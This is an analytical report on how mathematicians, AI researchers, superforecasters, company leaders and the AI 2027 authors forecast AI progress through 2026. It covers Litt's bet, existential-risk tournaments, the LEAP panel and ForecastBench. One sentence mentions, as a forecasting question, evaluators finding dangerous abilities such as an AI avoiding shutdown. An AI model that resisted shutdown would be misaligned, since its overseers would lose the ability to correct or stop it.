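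Besiroglu (2025) gives the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The best AI systems would have until March 2030 to become able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025, using up to $100,000 of computing per paper and without detailed mathematical guidance from anyone. Litt, whose fields include number theory, would be the judge.

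Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. If *p* is the probability that AI succeeds, Litt's expected profit in dollars is 250 × (1 − *p*) − 750 × *p* = 250 − 1,000*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 25%, so someone who offers these odds should think AI has less than a 25% chance of success. Litt wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

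After the Olympiad results in July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). An AI proof came 16 months later. Litt had said that good research takes months or years, and that he expected AI to struggle with long projects, planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that some or all of these problems might soon be solved, or might have been already.

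In an interview for Epoch AI's podcast, apparently around the end of 2025, Litt still put the chance that AI would meet the terms of the bet at around 25%, or a little higher. Besiroglu had by then become less confident too. Litt also gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, and predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem on its own in that time. He said he based his timeline on "primarily vibes".

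By February 2026 Litt expected to lose. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had been poorly calibrated about what existing models could do, "let alone near-future models". He thought the mistake showed more in the mood of his earlier comments than in their content, which had mostly been cautious. For example, he followed his "obviously not" of July 2025 with sensible caveats, but most readers would still have concluded that such a proof was a long way off.

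Litt conceded at the start of August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced ten new results on open problems. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. He told Be Giant that he had made two mistakes. He had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way, so he imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. In fact, the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also expected slower progress. He reasoned that a person who knew as much as the models would certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so they seemed to him to lack some essential abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected, and did not need others because they were so far ahead of people in other ways.

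If we treat the bet as lost, a 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. The 15% for the Riemann hypothesis gets 2 × 0.85² = 1.445. Someone who answered 50% to both would have scored 0.5 on each. Litt still deserves credit for making forecasts that anyone can score, and for conceding more than three years early even though he was the judge and could have waited.

Litt had meant the bet to test whether AI would be better than people at mathematical research generally. By the time of the podcast, he thought it was a very poor test, because some mathematicians write far more *Annals* papers than others without making the others redundant.

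### How other forecasters did

AI researchers predicted this progress less accurately than mathematicians did, despite working in the field. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

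VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in the previous survey in the series, in 2023, the estimate for AI solving a Millennium problem was 27 years, or about 2050. The estimate for proving theorems good enough for top journals was 22 years. If anything, the expected date for a Millennium problem moved later during a year in which AI got much better at mathematics. The change may mean little, because answers to such surveys depend heavily on how the question is asked. Still, Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years, some twenty years sooner than the researchers' median for a Millennium problem, although overtaking researchers sounds harder than solving one famous problem.

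| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyed AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | AI solves a Millennium-type problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Borcherds | Late 2024 | AI overtakes human researchers in about 2034 | Disputed, but probably earlier |
| Litt | About the end of 2025 | 15% chance of a Riemann proof within ten years | November 2026 |
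| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Riemann proof in the 2040s | November 2026 |
| Tao | 2026 | AI-assisted Riemann proof perhaps in 2050 | November 2026 |

Metaculus forecasters were also slow to update. Their predicted date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and it was still 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, two months after AI had solved Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier. Superforecasters did no better, giving a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

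A minority did expect rapid progress. In 2025, a panel of experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might finish within a year and a half. The pessimists mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as publicity.

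The optimists were right to take it seriously, but partly for the wrong reason. OpenAI solved the problem, not DeepMind, and the interview with Litt suggests that DeepMind's joint project may have relied on methods older than language models. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with one of the few accurate predictions about mathematics, made in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of claims about AI, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

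Some experts became less sure. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes a dinner on the evening before Alpöge's announcement. Someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that they shouldn't be sure of such things any more. This was good advice, but it didn't include a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score.

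### Why mathematicians expected slower progress

Mathematicians seem to have understood the problems better than they understood AI. In the podcast, Litt explained why he thought the Riemann hypothesis was within reach. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. He thought a proof of the original should look like one of those proofs, but some of their steps make no sense for ordinary whole numbers, so someone would have to find a substitute. Alpöge's proof largely fits this description. It derives from a different proof of the result about curves, by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and one difficulty was replacing a step that does not carry over easily to whole numbers.

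Litt also judged the relative difficulty of the problems well. He thought Navier–Stokes might be solved within ten years and gave the Riemann hypothesis a small but real chance. He thought people had almost no ideas for two other Millennium problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were the first two that AI solved. Two successes are a small sample, but his forecasts discriminated between the problems and were poorly calibrated about dates, much like those of Brier's rain forecasters.

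Another attempt to prove the hypothesis complicates this explanation. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written, without AI, a draft of more than 900 pages that takes a different approach from Alpöge's proof. Masullo says the draft still has problems. If it turns out to be correct, mathematicians were also too pessimistic about how soon a person could prove the hypothesis.

Mathematicians' knowledge may even have misled them about AI. They know which abilities a person needs to do good research, and it was natural to assume that AI would need the same abilities. The mistake Litt describes making is similar to that of Newcomb, who knew what a flying machine would need if engineers kept to the designs he had in mind. Borcherds avoided this error by using an analogy from outside mathematics, the failed predictions of chess players.

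The Epoch AI interviews also suggest that AI researchers were more likely than mathematicians to know how someone might fix the models' weaknesses. Tao and Chen named real weaknesses in the models of 2024. Specialised fields might offer only a dozen relevant papers to learn from, and models were bad at learning from failed attempts, partly because mathematicians publish their successes and not the mistakes that led to them. The interviewees suggested a few ways round these problems. Epoch AI's researchers added one that none of them had mentioned, which was to train models by rewarding good chains of reasoning, as OpenAI had done with o1. Litt later said that models trained this way had surprised him by how reliably they could apply known techniques.

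Forecasting the speed of AI progress also requires knowing past trends and how to extend them. Litt thought that models would probably start to do good research once they could do software projects that take a person six months. That link was reasonable, but it made a forecast about mathematics depend on one about software, where a number theorist has no particular advantage. People who followed AI closely did well on questions of this sort. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the best score by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

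Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, had trouble extending the trend. He admits that he had misread how test scores grow. The same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% will raise it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

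Even after correcting for this, someone watching test scores could easily have failed to predict what happened in 2026. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions that someone had already answered and having new ideas, and he could not tell from the trend how large that gap was. Litt also thought it was large, although as a mathematician he might have been expected to know its size. In the podcast he said that Olympiad problems were further from good research than some people supposed, and that he had not yet seen AI do some of what he thought research required.

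This evidence comes from very few people. Epoch AI chose its four interviewees, and only two of them gave dates in the article. Litt is well known partly because he was willing to bet, while sceptics who stayed vague made no forecasts that could be proved wrong. The forecasts are also not independent tests, since nearly all of them were wrong about the same sudden improvement in AI. If progress had stalled in early 2026, Litt would look wise and Schmidt rash, even though their reasoning would have been the same.

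Brilliant people have also overestimated how fast AI would improve. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and they were decades too early. A minister who moved every expert's predicted date closer would have made the forecasts more accurate in 2025 but much less accurate in 1958.

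## Superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders on AI progress since 2022

Few of the mathematicians who made predictions about AI had ever had their forecasts scored. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title by being unusually accurate about elections, wars and economic figures over weeks or months, though most of them do not work on AI. If forecasting skill is general, they should also be good at forecasting AI, and a minister could ask them instead of trying to judge anyone's brilliance or eloquence.

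The early evidence was mixed. In 2016 researchers asked 352 leading AI scientists when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared these forecasts with what happened by 2023 and concluded that the forecasts were "just right" overall. But language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised AI researchers, superforecasters and most other people, according to Piper and a co-author.

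### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of superforecasters and experts on these questions began just before that surprise. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on one of these dangers. Some of the 172 questions would be settled within three years, and others were about 2030, 2050 or 2100.

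The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process with four stages. People made forecasts alone, worked in teams with others from their own group, worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and then saw the reasoning of another team. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would change people's views in the right direction.

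In 2022, the organisers could not reward accuracy on questions about dates as distant as 2100, so for long-range questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. As with scoring people by their distance from the consensus, a drawback is that someone can do well by understanding a group that is wrong.

By the end, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that general outlook influenced their forecasts as well as knowledge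 of each subject.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

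That pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people, decades from now, would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were, which is harder to explain this way.

The format probably didn't help. In the discussion under the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded. Another said none of their conversations in comment threads had ever changed anyone's beliefs, and wanted video calls. The experts' median is also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because the experts were an unusual group and many of them dropped out. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which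 many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, discussed AI for eight weeks with 11 experts worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

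Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement does not seem to have come from misunderstanding. Estimates moved only slightly, and little of that change came from persuasion. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

These two projects are good evidence that a strong case from a well-informed person rarely changes a skilled forecaster's mind about AI risk. They cannot show whether the sceptics were sensibly resisting eloquence or ignoring good arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust for forecasting anything. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started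 from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the four main AI results, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

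| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Those forecasts get Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would get 0.5. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts had expected a gold medal in 2030.

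The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. The same unexpected improvement in language models affected all four results, so the combined likelihood ratio is probably closer to the 2 to 4 that a single result gives than to 65, the product of all four. If the results had been independent, an observer who began with even odds on which group understood AI better would have ended at about 65 to 1 for the experts.

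The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI, but less accurate about climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both kinds of technology. Their forecasts about AI may have been better because they knew more about it, but they may also just have been readier to believe that technology would advance quickly.

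Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

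Individual superforecasters and experts, however, did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Even that median was only slightly better than predicting no change, and there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

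Superforecasters' skill at predicting world politics therefore carried over partly to AI. They knew enough about probability to match specialists on unfamiliar subjects and to forecast far better than the public. But their habit of assuming that things will stay much as they are, which works well on most political questions, probably made their AI forecasts less accurate. The minister would have done better to ask the experts about the technology, and better still to average everyone's forecasts and look at a graph.

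### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter's estimates of the risks were roughly the same as those of the whole group.

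The institute compared short-range accuracy with people's opinions about the long run, because nobody can yet measure their long-range accuracy. The result shows only that this comparison can't be used to decide which opinion is right. Short-range and long-range accuracy may still be related. Suppose half of the most accurate forecasters think the risk is high and half think it is low, and the same is true of the least accurate. The correlation is then zero, even if the accurate forecasters who think the risk is high turn out to have the best judgement of all.

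The test was also weak because it had only 38 questions, many of them about climate technology or weapons. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, and this narrow range of skill would have hidden part of any relationship. The institute itself says only that short-range accuracy gives limited evidence "so far".

People on both sides tend to claim more than this. Neither superforecasters' record on politics nor their poor forecasts of AI test results can establish whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 6%. The poor forecasts would be stronger evidence for the higher figure if the sceptics' low estimates depended on AI staying weak, but in the 2023 project they mostly didn't. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%.

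The two groups did disagree about the speed of progress over the longer term. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried expert in 2045. Rapid progress since 2022 makes 2450 look less plausible, though neither group thought short-range results would do much to settle their disagreement. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown, and they expected it to close only about 5% of the gap.

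Estimates of low probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that this would affect superforecasters and experts less, but nobody in the discussion cited a test of that. One reader pointed out that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that it matched their own view.

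The disagreement may matter less than it seems for some policies. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying just as they would to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament asked people once, just before AI changed dramatically. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys people every month for three years and so can show how they respond to events. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people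 from the AI industry. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that experts disagree a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A minister who consults a single expert therefore sees only part of the uncertainty, even if that expert gives a wide range. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts also fall far short of AI company heads' statements that superintelligence will arrive soon.

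The institute does not seem to have published a full scoring of the panel yet, but some results are clear. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. When the institute asked for forecasts in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while people were still answering the survey, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, METR's results showed about as much progress as the forecasters had expected in eight months.

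Superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters also expected models to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. If frequent updating helps make superforecasters accurate, as it seemed to in the Good Judgment Project, they may already have corrected much of their 2022 mistake.

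The panel's dates are easy to misread, though. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning an AI system that is better than 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The median expert's date was 2050, but that assumed it would happen before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts therefore in effect gave it roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of happening by 2050.

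The institute made a mistake of this kind itself. It asked panellists in an early question to predict how the panel would later judge the speed of progress, but the first report presented the answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these are different. Someone might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording and said the error did not affect its main findings. titotal thought many panellists had probably misread the question too, and recommended asking directly how likely each speed of progress was.

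### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, whose own forecasts about mathematics were too low, used the panel's data to compare how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly.

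Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table compares his forecasts with more typical ones. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
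| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task by the end of 2026 (80% success) | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by the spring, and Todd's figure looked on track |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | No comparable figure | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% | No figure given | 5.7% |

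Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% only in 2030, and AI got close to that figure more than three years early. He did better on software tasks. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, which he predicted would reach $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Of the five forecasts he assessed, three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow.

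A separate group did better in a survey at the start of 2025 about that year's results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right (see the mathematicians' case). Epoch AI reports that they were also fairly close on a test of simple computer use, predicting 60% when the result was 72.6%. They underestimated AI by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%. The survey probably attracted people who follow AI tests closely, and they only had to forecast one year ahead. Still, the results suggest that following the relevant trend helped more than general forecasting skill.

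Todd's ranking of the groups rests on only a few questions, from a period when AI progress sped up, which favours whoever was most optimistic at the start. Todd had also argued in 2025 that AGI was quite possible by 2030, so the conclusion suits him, although he is open about what he got wrong.

### The record of company leaders

Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. The minister could use a rule like this to adjust their forecasts, because a consistent bias is easy to correct.

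But a leader whose forecast arrives a year late has still been wrong about the date. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a prediction as missed if it has not come true by its deadline. In September 2026 it listed five settled predictions and counted four as misses. One was Hinton's about radiologists, and the other three came from heads of AI companies:

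- Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025.

The only correct prediction was of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The site has no named authors and deliberately records the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one correct prediction out of five is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general. Its verdicts also leave out some context. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Amodei's prediction was too early for software in general, and whether it has since come true depends on whose code is counted.

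Company leaders see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power their companies have ordered. Their forecasts are also partly plans, since a leader who predicts a better coding model can put a thousand people to work on it. These advantages help most in predicting what AI will be able to do next year, and much less in predicting what hospitals, courts and tax offices will do with it. That may be why leaders have been more accurate about capabilities than about agents joining the workforce.

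Company leaders' forecasts can be accurate even though the leaders need to impress investors. Between 2025 and 2026, people who dismissed their claims as sales talk did worse than people who believed the claims but expected them to come true later. But because the leaders have this incentive, the minister cannot tell from one accurate period whether they had good judgement or their marketing happened to come true.

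Company leaders also disagree with one another. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, lists Musk as expecting AGI by the end of 2026 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as giving about a 50% chance by 2030. Neither outcome would prove Hassabis's 50% forecast wrong, but Musk's will be wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by his deadline. An earlier deadline Musk gave had already passed when he made this forecast.

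Todd's rule is hardest to apply to these longer forecasts. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that AGI would arrive within about five years. If they are late by the same proportion as in Todd's rule, it would arrive in five to 15 years, between 2030 and 2040. A government would plan schools quite differently for 2030 than for 2040, and nobody has yet been able to check whether the rule works over such long periods.

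### How AI 2027 has held up

The best-documented forecast of very fast progress comes from outside the companies. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate its own development and far surpass people by the end of 2027. They said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. On balance, they expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario.

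In February 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025. They worked out how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025, from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
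| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

On the first of these, models improved less than a fifth as much as predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were more accurate. The scenario correctly predicted that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and increasingly useful to programmers. However, as the graders said of one passage, some of this was already true when they published the scenario.

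The choice of method affects the grade. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, gave 75%. The trend in software tasks was at 66% of the pace shown on a graph the group had published with an error, but 104% of the pace their model actually implied. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But by then they had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the improvement is not entirely due to faster progress. They also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey they had used to predict public concern about AI showed no increase.

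Revenue, by contrast, was higher than in the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, although they were using the same model of AI progress.

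In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect below 4%. They now think that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they want an industry-wide pause.

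This group deserves more credit than most because they made specific predictions, graded them in public and explained their errors. But they graded themselves, and they changed their conclusions a great deal because of a single estimate from METR, which considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the usual speed plausible. It is too early to know whether they were right to do so.

### Where caution did better

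Almost all of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of change were about what AI can do or how much money AI companies make. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar result from an earlier tournament. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could have been chance. Even in programming, where AI has advanced most, its effect on people's work was hard to predict. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them.

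Firms take time to put a better model to use. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks, though that was more than most of the panel had expected. Gizmodo reports that the panel's experts expect AI to help with 18% of American work hours by 2030.

These slower quantities matter more than the test scores for many of a minister's decisions. Next year's tax revenue, for example, depends on wages and profits, not on a model's FrontierMath score. On such questions, she would have done well since 2022 to assume little change and to give less weight to the people who best predicted the technology.

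Caution is also easy to overrate on questions like these, because cautious forecasters score well until something happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance each year of a large jump in unemployment, another gives 10%, and the jump comes only in the tenth year. Over the first nine years, the cautious forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.0002 against 0.02. Over all ten, the other forecaster does better, with 0.18 against 0.20. Since 2022 the minister has seen only quiet years for employment, so she can't judge from the cautious forecasters' good record on jobs how they would do in a year like the tenth.

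## Language models: mathematical skill, fluency and forecasting accuracy

Researchers can test whether the language models that do well at mathematics also do well at persuasion and forecasting. The same model can attempt Olympiad problems, argue with strangers about politics and give probabilities for next month's inflation figures, and each task produces a score. Researchers can also change one thing about a model, such as how long it works on a question, and test it again. Nobody has made the same comparison in people by putting several hundred of them through a hard mathematics exam, a persuasion contest and a long forecasting tournament.

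### How ForecastBench works

The answer to a forecasting question may already be in a model's training data. A model trained on newspapers from 2023 needs no forecasting skill to answer whether anyone detonated a nuclear weapon that year. Earlier researchers tried to avoid this problem by using events from after a model's training cutoff, but cutoff dates are estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer information. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using only questions whose answers were not yet known when the forecasts were submitted.

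Developers receive 1,000 new questions every two weeks and have 24 hours to return the forecasts, which is too little time to answer by hand. A program writes the "dataset" questions by filling in templates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

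For comparison, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered some of the same questions in 2024. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast, which is harder to beat than a typical member's. Their Brier score counts only one of the two outcomes, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, not 0.5.

In the first results, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, which had access to the market prices, 0.122. The best model without them scored 0.136.

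| Results published | Best AI system | Gap behind the superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.020 |
| About the start of 2026 | A preview of Grok 4.20 | 0.017 |
| October 2026 | A specialised system | Less than 0.001 |

The second row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* and the third from its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Harford gives the October 2026 figures on a newer index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.0967 and 0.0973.

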